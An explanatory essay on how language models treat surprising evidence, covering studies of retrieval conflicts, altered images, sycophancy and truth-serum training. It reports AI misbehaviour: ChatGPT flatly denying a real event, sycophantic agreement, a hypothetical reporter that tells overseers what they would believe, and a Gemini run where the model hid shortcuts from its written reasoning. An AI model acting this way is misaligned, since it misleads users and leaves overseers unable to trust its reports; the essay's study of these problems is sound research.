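It is hard to tell a refuted claim from one that most experts merely doubt. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few accepted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that bacteria were a major cause. The proposal was unexpected, but nobody had refuted it. A fair answer at the time would have included the fact that most doctors disagreed, the early evidence, and a modest estimate of the chance that the idea was right. As better evidence came in, only that estimate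 would have needed to rise at first, because most doctors changed their minds much later.

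## Do models report evidence that contradicts what they expect?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and flew him out of the country. Hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots why it had happened. It used the free versions because most people use those, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service that promises real-time web content, answered that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

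ChatGPT probably failed the first time because it didn't search the web. The training data for that version ended in September 2024, so its information may have been out of date. But the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a second test two days later, in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on the answer. If the system flagged the question because it sounded strange, then it used less computing power to check a claim because the claim was surprising.

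Lacking current information is a different fault from treating an unlikely report as false. A model whose training data ends in 2024 can truthfully say that it doesn't know what happened in 2026, but the absence of a 2026 event from that data isn't evidence that the event didn't happen. ChatGPT instead denied the event and, as Marcus reports, blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

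The question was some evidence that the event had happened. Suppose a model gave such a capture a 1% chance, and people are 200 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of about 67%. At that probability, the model shouldn't state the capture as fact, and it certainly shouldn't deny it without searching.

### When a document disagrees with the model

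When a chatbot searches the web, the software adds the pages it finds to the model's prompt. The model then has two sources, the pages and what it learned in training, which researchers call stored or parametric knowledge. The two can conflict because a page is wrong or because the stored knowledge is wrong or out of date.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how six models responded when a document contradicted their own answers. They used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document that contained the answer, and altered that answer by different amounts. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface. The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it.

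One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, which was wrong. With different versions of the document, it answered as follows:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected a dose ten times too high but accepted one 50% too high. A pharmacist would also be more likely to miss the second error.

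Overall, the models relied too much on the documents. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then tried a correction that kept whichever answer the model was more confident in, after adjusting for models' usually higher confidence when given a document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It adopted wrong documents about two thirds less often but rejected correct ones four times as often. At those rates, the correction prevents more errors than it causes only if the document is the wrong source in at least a quarter of conflicts. Recent news from a reliable outlet is unlikely to be wrong that often. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly from memory and 97% with a correct document,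 so when the two conflicted on news, the model was usually wrong.

Other studies disagree about how often models follow documents. One from 2021 found that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while one from 2024 found that they followed it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the researchers made the documents. The earlier team swapped one name for another in an existing passage, so the rest still fitted the original name. If someone changes Paris to Rome in an article about the Eiffel Tower, for example, the article may still mention the Seine. The later team used fluent new passages that supported the false answer throughout.

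If this explanation is right, there was good reason to doubt the documents given to the models in the earlier study, because a passage that contradicts itself probably contains an error. But the explanation is an inference from the two studies, and Jeripity Venkata didn't test it by giving the same models both kinds of document.

The paper's own experiments used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each came with one confident false sentence. In some runs the model answered the question first, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source. A smaller test with 100 of the questions told the model which source to use. The models gave the false answer this often:

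| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then the question | 98% | 99% | 85% |
| Model answers first, obscure fact | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Model answers first, well-known fact | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 51% |

The instruction made by far the largest difference. A model given a sentence and then a question may assume that the user wants the answer in the sentence, so repeating a false claim doesn't show that the model would otherwise have accepted it. Still, these results suggest that recent models seldom reject a surprising statement in the prompt. ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January fits that pattern, since by then it had searched and had the news in its context.

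### Counting legs in altered pictures

When shown pictures, models often report what they expect to see instead of what is there. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a puma with a fifth leg. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time on average, and only 2% of the time when counting legs. About 76% of their answers matched what common knowledge, or the pattern in the rest of the picture, would suggest.

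Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that processes images, and it was 95% accurate on the leg-counting task. Information about the extra legs was therefore available to the models, but their answers didn't reflect it. Removing the background, which made the subject less recognisable, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Telling them to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped very little.

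People found some of these pictures hard too, and their scores under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an easier set of 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, mostly with only a few things to count, such as the ears of a four-eared rabbit. People answered correctly on 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

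Models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors. They did so in about two thirds of cases where a part had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% of cases where one had been added. The rise from 17% in the 2025 study to 49.5% doesn't show that models have improved, because the two sets of pictures differ in difficulty.

These results come from models with their reasoning turned off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on in four open models, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 percentage points. Warning all the models that some images were altered raised it by 4.3 points. But they didn't test GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, and they didn't include the most capable models now available.

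Making a picture less familiar can also help. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reused some of the 2025 pictures, flipped them, and asked models to report the number of legs as a number of "items". Average accuracy on the animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2% across 14 models. Vo and colleagues found that showing a model examples of altered animals didn't help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help.

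The problem extends beyond pictures of animals. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93% on original pictures to 15% on altered ones. On medical images it fell from 61% to 32%, and two thirds of its answers on the altered images were the expected ones. This is worrying because a scan is most useful when it shows something unexpected. The effect varies with the subject, though. On industrial images, GPT-5 was more accurate on the altered pictures (85%) than on the originals (73%).

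The question was about the animal in the picture, which has five legs whether or not someone edited the picture. "Five" therefore has a p close to 1, however low its q was. A model that answers "four" can't be defended on the grounds that five-legged pumas hardly exist and the picture is probably fake.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Expectations also influence how models judge arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, even though the conclusion is false. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 short arguments of this kind and tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B called the arguments valid this often:

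| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | Implausible | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 2% | 0% |

When the model answered immediately, it rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and accepted a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions. Reasoning step by step removed most of this bias, and nearly all of it for Qwen3-14B.

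The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity when it called an argument valid with its activity when it called one invalid, and took the average difference as a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two directions were similar, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.64, while directions for unrelated concepts were much less similar to the validity direction. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. The bias was stronger in models where the two directions were more alike.

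This kind of mistake matters when a model weighs evidence for a surprising claim. If the model rates an argument as weaker because its conclusion is unlikely, it counts the claim's low prior twice.

Implausible content can make a sentence harder for a model to understand. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" and "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The grammar is the same, but mailmen don't normally seat waiters. The models did about equally well on both kinds when the sentences were simple. They did worse on the implausible ones when the sentences had more clauses, by more than 9 percentage points at the most complex level. Reasoning improved accuracy, but in some cases the model refused in its written reasoning to report the implausible relationship. On questions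 about what an action led to, however, plausible content lowered accuracy.

### Looking for evidence that could disagree

A model can't report contrary evidence that it never looks for. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three and hear whether each fitted. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers rising by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Testing 3, 5, 9 would have shown the guess was wrong, because that set contradicts the guess but still fits the rule. The habit of looking for support rather than contradiction is called confirmation bias.

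In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to 11 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Qwen3-32B with reasoning ran about one test that contradicted its guess for every seven that agreed with it, and found the rule in 41% of games. When the prompt told it to try numbers opposite in some way to the last ones, the ratio rose to about one for every two, and it found the rule in 61% of games. Across the six models with reasoning, this prompt and a similar one raised success from 42% to 56% on average. Results were mixed for the models without reasoning.

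Testing examples that fit a guess can be useful, because a "no" can refute the guess if the real rule is narrower. In this experiment the rules were mostly broad, so testing examples that didn't fit the guess was more useful. The models also received a clear answer to every test, so the study measures which evidence they look for, not whether they report it honestly. But ChatGPT seems to have failed at looking for evidence on 3 January, when it didn't run the search that would have shown it was wrong.

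### Does doubting documents protect users?

Many implausible documents are false. Wu and colleagues give the example of Google's AI summaries, which in 2024 recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved satirical or mistaken pages. False material also circulated about Maduro's capture, which really happened. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* and PolitiFact both identified fake images of it. A chatbot that accepted everything it retrieved would have correctly reported the capture but also treated the fake photographs as real.

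Someone can also plant false text for a chatbot to find. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a single unsupported sentence made GPT-5.5 abandon its first answer on 71% of the well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick was more resistant, which protected some of its correct answers. When a prompt reminded it of its first answer before giving the false sentence, it adopted the falsehood on 57% of the questions it had originally got right and 83% of those it had got wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference between questions they had got right and wrong.

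But a filter for implausibility gives little protection against a careful liar, who would write 45 mg instead of 300 mg. It mostly stops crude errors, and it also stops surprising truths. Telling a model to trust its own knowledge has the same drawback. That instruction cut GPT-5.5's acceptance of false sentences to 6%, but a model that followed it on 3 January would have kept denying the capture even after reading the news. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but hasn't tested whether this works against deliberate attacks.

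A better rule would have the model consider whether the fact could have changed since training. The director of *Interstellar* will always be Christopher Nolan, so a page that names someone else is probably wrong. But a country's president can change at any time, so the model's memory is only weak evidence against a newer report that contradicts it.

The rule should also account for how hard the evidence would be to fake. Anyone can generate a photograph of a prisoner in minutes, but the real operation had effects in many places, which a forger would also have had to invent. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) carried Associated Press reports of disrupted travel in the Caribbean and protests in American cities.

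What a source contains and whether it is accurate are separate questions, and a chatbot can answer both. It can say that a page gives the maximum dose as 300 mg, but that this is ten times the usual limit. It can also say that the puma in a picture has five legs, and that someone may have edited the picture. If it says only that the puma has four legs, the user doesn't learn what the picture shows or that it may be fake.

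## Does rewarding the expected answer make a model less honest?

A model that gives a five-legged puma four legs may have miscounted, which is an honest mistake. But if its internal activity represents five legs and it answers "four" because usual answers earned more reward in training, it isn't reporting what its own evidence supports. Economists have long studied how rewards can have this effect on people, because they want to know how to pay for answers that nobody can check.

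### Paying people to agree

The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. In the ESP game, which collected labels for more than 100 million images, two players saw the same picture and typed words, and they scored whenever both had typed the same one. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, who invented the game, called such schemes output agreement. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, describe a player who recognises the bird in a picture as a woodcock. If she doubts that her partner knows the species, she does better to type "bird", which is true but less informative.

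Sometimes the answer that pays best is false. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples works as a story about two witnesses, Ann and Ben, who must each say whether a traffic light was red or green. They earn money only if they agree, and both know these odds:

| Situation | Chance | Ann saw | Ben saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 40% | green | nothing |
| Red light, Ben's view blocked | 35% | red | nothing |
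| Red light, Ben's view clear | 25% | red | red |

Suppose Ann starts out telling the truth. When Ben sees nothing, there is a 53% chance (0.40/0.75) that the light was green, so he says "green". Ann can work this out, and when she sees a red light, there is a 58% chance (0.35/0.60) that Ben saw nothing and will say "green", so she says "green" too. Ann now says "green" every time, and Ben does best to say it even after seeing a red light. In a quarter of all cases, both witnesses say the light was green when they know it was red. Waggoner and Chen show that this can happen even when the true answer is almost always the same.

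The players could also settle on a better outcome, in which both report what their common knowledge supports. Common knowledge is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. Output agreement always has this outcome, and it is stable, meaning that neither player gains by changing their answer alone. Waggoner and Chen prove that without a way to check answers, no payment scheme can guarantee more than this unless its designer assumes something about what the players know. Nearly every payment scheme without such a check also has a stable outcome in which the players ignore their evidence and say the same thing every time.

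Rewarding agreement can affect a language model even if it doesn't reason about a partner, because training makes rewarded answers more likely. Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards samples for matching the most common answer, is a form of output agreement among samples of one model. Whether the result is dishonest depends on what happens to the model's knowledge. If training erases the correct answer, the model is worse informed but still reports the information it has. If the knowledge remains and only the answers change, the model is in Ann's position.

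### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, published a scheme that doesn't pay for agreement. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share / predicted share).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Prelec called the scheme the Bayesian Truth Serum.

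Suppose 65% of people answer yes to a question and 35% answer no, but they had predicted 75% and 25%. "No" scores ln(0.35/0.25) = +0.34 and "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14. Although fewer people answered no, it scores higher because its share was larger than people predicted.

A separate score encourages accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If everyone in the example predicts 75% and 25%, each loses about 0.025, which equals the average gain from the answers. When the two scores are weighted equally, they always add up to zero across the group, so the group can't raise its total payment by colluding.

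If q is the predicted share, the formula is the logarithm of the actual share plus the answer's surprisal, using natural logarithms instead of bits. Higher surprisal therefore raises an answer's score, the reverse of a surprise penalty. But rarity alone isn't enough for a good score. If 3% of people say the Moon landings were fake and everyone predicted 5%, that answer scores ln(0.03/0.05) = −0.51.

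### Why the surprisingly popular answer is often right

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this idea into a rule of picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority.

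Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with an idealised model in which everyone applies Bayes' rule perfectly. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
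| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical for both questions, so no method that uses only these can get both right. The predictions distinguish the questions, because "yes" got fewer votes than anyone predicted for Philadelphia and more than anyone predicted for Columbia.

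The Philadelphia column also makes it possible to compare what the two payment schemes reward. The expected payments below assume a large group in which everyone else is honest, and they leave out the score for predictions:

| | Agreement: saying yes | Agreement: saying no | Truth serum: saying yes | Truth serum: saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who believes yes | 0.86 | 0.14 | +0.01 | −0.55 |
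| Someone who believes no | 0.71 | 0.29 | −0.14 | +0.32 |

When people are paid for agreeing with others, someone who has heard of Harrisburg earns more than twice as much by saying yes as by saying no. Under the truth serum, people who have heard of Harrisburg and people who haven't both earn more by answering honestly. This works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no expects more people to say no than the rest of the group predicts, and therefore expects "no" to score well.

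Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no decisions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split and the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

A vote can count a prior too often, as it did with the artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of estimating its price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each of them knew that expensive works are rare and lowered their estimate accordingly, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule compensated by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

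The rule can pick a wrong answer if the evidence people have is misleading. People can also manipulate it by predicting that unrealistically few others will choose the answer they want to win, which is one reason to pay for accurate predictions.

### Samples from one model are not a crowd

The people in these studies had learned different things about Pennsylvania. But samples from one model come from the same parameters and prompt, and they differ only because the software picks tokens at random. If three samples in ten give Canberra as the capital of Australia, those three are based on the same information as the other seven.

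Prelec's proof assumes that people have independent evidence, share a prior, and can treat their own answer as a clue to other people's answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, argue that answers sampled from a model can meet these conditions. The samples share a prior because they come from the same model, and they are drawn independently. But they provide evidence about what the model believes, not about the world. If the model is wrong, asking it 64 times gives a more precise estimate of its wrong belief.

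The scheme also needs useful predictions. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) adapted the idea to classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. A classifier doesn't predict what other classifiers will answer, so Luo and Liu trained extra programs to predict how many would agree. A language model can write down its own prediction, but the prediction has to underestimate how often the correct answer is given. In the Australian example, Canberra wins only if the samples predict less than 30% for it. If they predict exactly 30%, both answers score zero, so a model that predicted its own answers perfectly would make the rule useless.

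The guarantees have two other gaps. Most of them are exact only for very large groups. On a yes-or-no question, a group whose members all state the opposite of what they believe also gets the same reward as an honest group. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this outcome because a chatbot starts out mostly truthful.

### Choosing "surprisingly likely" answers

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, found a way to apply the idea without asking for predictions. The score of an answer is

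probability after the question / probability after a bare question mark.

Suppose someone asks which Dutch city is home to the government. A model gives Amsterdam a probability of 40% and The Hague 30%. When the prompt is only a question mark, it gives them 2% and 0.5%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 20 for Amsterdam and 60 for The Hague, so ranking by this ratio puts The Hague first, which is correct, even though Amsterdam was the more probable answer to the question.

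Goel used this score to choose among the listed answers in TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common myths. The results for the larger models were:

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable per token | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The gain over choosing the most probable answer is up to 24 percentage points, but much of it may have little to do with surprise. Raw probability puts long answers at a disadvantage, and for the LLaMA models, adjusting for length alone brings most of the improvement. The ratio adds another 4 to 7 points.

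The method also did badly on some kinds of question. With LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on misconceptions rose from 33% to 73%, but accuracy on questions about logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers, fell from 86% to 29%. Accuracy also fell from 75% to 8% on misinformation, where the right response was often "I have no comment." Such a bland reply is never surprisingly likely, so the method tends to reject it.

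TruthfulQA's questions target popular mistakes, so it favours any method that avoids popular answers. Goel noticed that giving rarity even more weight could appear to improve the results further. Goel also tested the ratio on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, where it improved accuracy or left it almost unchanged. These were multiple-choice tests of old base models, so they don't show what would happen if a current chatbot used the ratio to write its own answers.

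### Using the truth serum in training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe. When a user states an opinion, agreement becomes the expected reply, and raters often reward it. A sycophantic model therefore behaves much like a player in an output agreement game who has already seen their partner's answer.

Mytsyk and colleagues tried to train this out of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, using the truth serum as the reward. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's stated opinion. The model responded to each training question 64 times, each time giving an answer and predicting how many people would say "true". The reward depended only on these responses, not on the correct answer.

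They measured sycophancy by asking 100 test questions with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changed. Training reduced this from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The truth serum outperformed SMART, a method that uses correct answers but left sycophancy at 17%. Two other kinds of training that use correct answers did about as well as the truth serum or better:

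| Training | Answers that still changed | Accuracy gain with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | 13 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | 17 points |
| Imitating prepared examples | 1% | 22 points |

The truth serum also took about 80 times as much computation as imitating examples, so it would mainly suit cases where nobody has a list of correct answers.

It is unclear why the method worked. In theory, the score for answers should reduce sycophancy, while the score for predictions only keeps the predictions accurate. But when Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only the answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so it can look perfectly honest when judged by sycophancy, even though its accuracy falls to about 50%. When they rewarded only the predictions, sycophancy still fell by 14 points,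 which their theory can't explain.

They suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers made the difference. Another scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, rewards a response for matching another, and gives a larger reward when the matching answer has been rare in the past. It reduced sycophancy by 15 points. Two schemes with no extra reward for rarity did not significantly reduce sycophancy. But they also compare each response with only one or two others, which makes their rewards noisier and might be why they failed.

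The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other models. Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training on four more small models. On the true-or-false questions, Llama, Qwen and Gemma changed little. Phi-3 improved, but only after the researchers picked a version by hand, because their usual method had selected one that gave the same answer regardless of the user's opinion. They ran each experiment once.

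Where this training works, it brings a model's answers closer to its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that a model with false beliefs would keep them. In the terms used here, the reward encourages honest reporting. It improved accuracy because SmolLM3 could already answer many questions correctly but abandoned those answers under pressure.

### When people supply the expected answer

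Rewarding a model for matching people's judgments creates a similar incentive. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may have inferred that the diamond is gone while a person watching the screen still believes it is there.

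The owners could train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the AI's internal activity. People would label examples where they think they know the truth and reward the reporter for matching their labels. Two different kinds of reporter could do well on these examples. A direct translator would answer with the information in the AI's internal activity, while a human simulator would work out what a person watching the screen would believe and give that as its answer.

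Suppose people label 1,000 examples, and the camera fools them in ten. The direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. Training on the labels therefore favours the simulator, which will say the diamond is safe whenever the camera fools people into thinking so. Even perfect labels might not solve the problem, because both reporters would match all of them and we couldn't tell from the score which one the training had produced.

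This is an argument about what could happen, not a finding about existing models. The human simulator has to model people's beliefs as well as the vault, so the direct translator is simpler and training might find it first. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in the worst case and didn't find one.

OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tested a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. A strong model that imitated its supervisor perfectly would copy all of its errors. The researchers therefore added a confidence term, which makes the quantity that training minimises

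(1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the model's own rounded answer.

Rounding turns a probability of 90% for "yes" into a plain "yes". Suppose the supervisor says "no", the strong model leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75. If the rounded answer stays fixed, the mismatch is smallest when the strong model gives "yes" a probability of 75%, so the model can keep disagreeing with its supervisor. Without the extra term, training would push that probability towards zero.

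On language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the supervisor, this method recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. The term only reduces the pressure to agree with the supervisor and gives no bonus for rare answers. It protects the student's confident mistakes as well as its confident corrections.

### An accidental penalty on openness

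The closest thing to a real experiment on this question is a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would have thought it far more successful than it was. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

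Google's penalty differed from a surprise penalty in three ways. It lowered the reward for mentioning a shortcut, whether or not anyone expected the model to take one. It concerned the model's own conduct, while a surprise penalty applies to any improbable claim, including claims about battles or drug doses. And the model could avoid it by staying silent, whereas a model that has to name a capital would avoid a surprise penalty by naming the expected city.

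Both penalties have the weakness of acting on what the model writes, not on the facts it is writing about. If a developer penalizes unlikely answers and sees fewer of them, the model may be making fewer mistakes or leaving out more surprising truths. The Gemini result makes the second possibility plausible, but it comes from one accident. A direct test would penalize unexpected answers in training and then check whether the model's internal activity still indicates the correct answer when its text doesn't.

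### What developers say they want

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's rules for such conflicts. Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. The honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts, so they don't stop it from writing a report on deceptive tactics. Businesses that build products on Claude may tell it not to answer certain questions, but they may not have it give false information that could deceive users.

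In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The rules in the February 2025 version include that the model should not lie or be sycophantic, and should take an objective point of view. The rules on lying and objectivity are defaults that a user can change, for example to practise a debate. Where people disagree, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its support and the evidence for it.

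Support and evidence can conflict. Suppose a food agency says that an additive is harmless, but two large new trials suggest that it raises blood pressure. After weighing all the evidence, including the agency's judgment, a model puts the chance of a real effect at 70%. Under Anthropic's rule, it should give roughly that figure and can add that the agency disagrees. OpenAI's rule allows the same answer, but if most official bodies agree with the agency, a model that weighted support more than evidence would mention the trials only briefly.

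Askell and Carlsmith say that the constitution plays a crucial role in training, but that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. If raters trust the agency and mark down the 70% answer, they reward the model for doing the opposite of what the constitution requires.

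## How can surprising claims be tested instead of suppressed?

Raters who mark down the 70% answer about the food additive usually can't quickly check whether it is right, so they judge it by how it sounds. Where a quick test exists, a developer can let a model propose unlikely answers and keep the ones that pass. Mathematics and programming have the best tests, and most of the evidence comes from those fields.

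### Do fewer errors mean fewer new ideas?

A new idea can look like a mistake, because both depart from what is usual. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues therefore expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative too (*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, 2025). They tried three methods on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. Retrieval-augmented generation adds relevant documents to the prompt. The third method, DoLa, uses the fact that a model processes text in a series of layers. When the model picks each token, DoLa favours those whose probability is higher at the last layer than at an earlier one.

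The models wrote programs without using forbidden techniques, and stories that had to meet up to 39 requirements. Banerjee and colleagues separated convergent creativity (solving the problem within the rules) from divergent creativity (producing different ideas). For programs, they measured divergent creativity by the share of techniques that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, they measured how rarely the text repeated its own phrases.

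Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most models, by up to 12.5% on programs and by about 2% to 8% on stories. DoLa mostly lowered it, by up to about 2.5% on programs and by 2% to 8% on stories. Retrieval changed it by −5% to +3%, with no clear pattern, though the retrieved documents were coding tutorials that fitted the problems poorly. Convergent creativity hardly changed under any of the three methods.

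DoLa comes closest to a surprise penalty. The version that Banerjee and colleagues describe rules out any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, however good the token might be. But they suspect that DoLa reduces creativity because it subtracts the early layers' predictions, and those layers best indicated whether an answer would be creative. When they modified DoLa to strengthen the layers linked to creativity but kept the cutoff, divergent creativity rose in the LLaMA and Qwen models. So the cutoff is probably not the main reason for the loss.

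The study shows that a method for reducing errors doesn't have to make a model's output more conventional. But it didn't measure factual accuracy, so it can't show how each method's gain in accuracy compares with its loss of creativity. Its measure of divergent creativity also counted unusual techniques in programs that didn't work.

Work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 deals with that last problem by requiring output to be both new and good. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* defines

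novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

Originality is the share of short word sequences in the output that don't appear in the model's training text, and quality measures how well the output does the task. Their harmonic mean, a kind of average, stays low if either is low. Nonsense with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while a text with 0.5 for both gets 0.5.

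An earlier version of the work, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2025), compared a 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-7B, with a version that had gone through further training, including training on preferences. GPT-4o scored the quality. Using sequences of five words, the averages were:

| Task | Originality: base | Originality: further trained | Quality: base | Quality: further trained |
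|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of poetry | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Short stories | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Unusual uses of tools | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Further training improved both originality and quality. The final paper covers more models and attributes the gains from size and further training mainly to quality, while using a better base model of the same size increased originality. Asking a model to be original worked less well and often made the output worse. In the earlier version, raising the temperature kept increasing originality, but beyond a certain point quality fell so much that novelty fell too.

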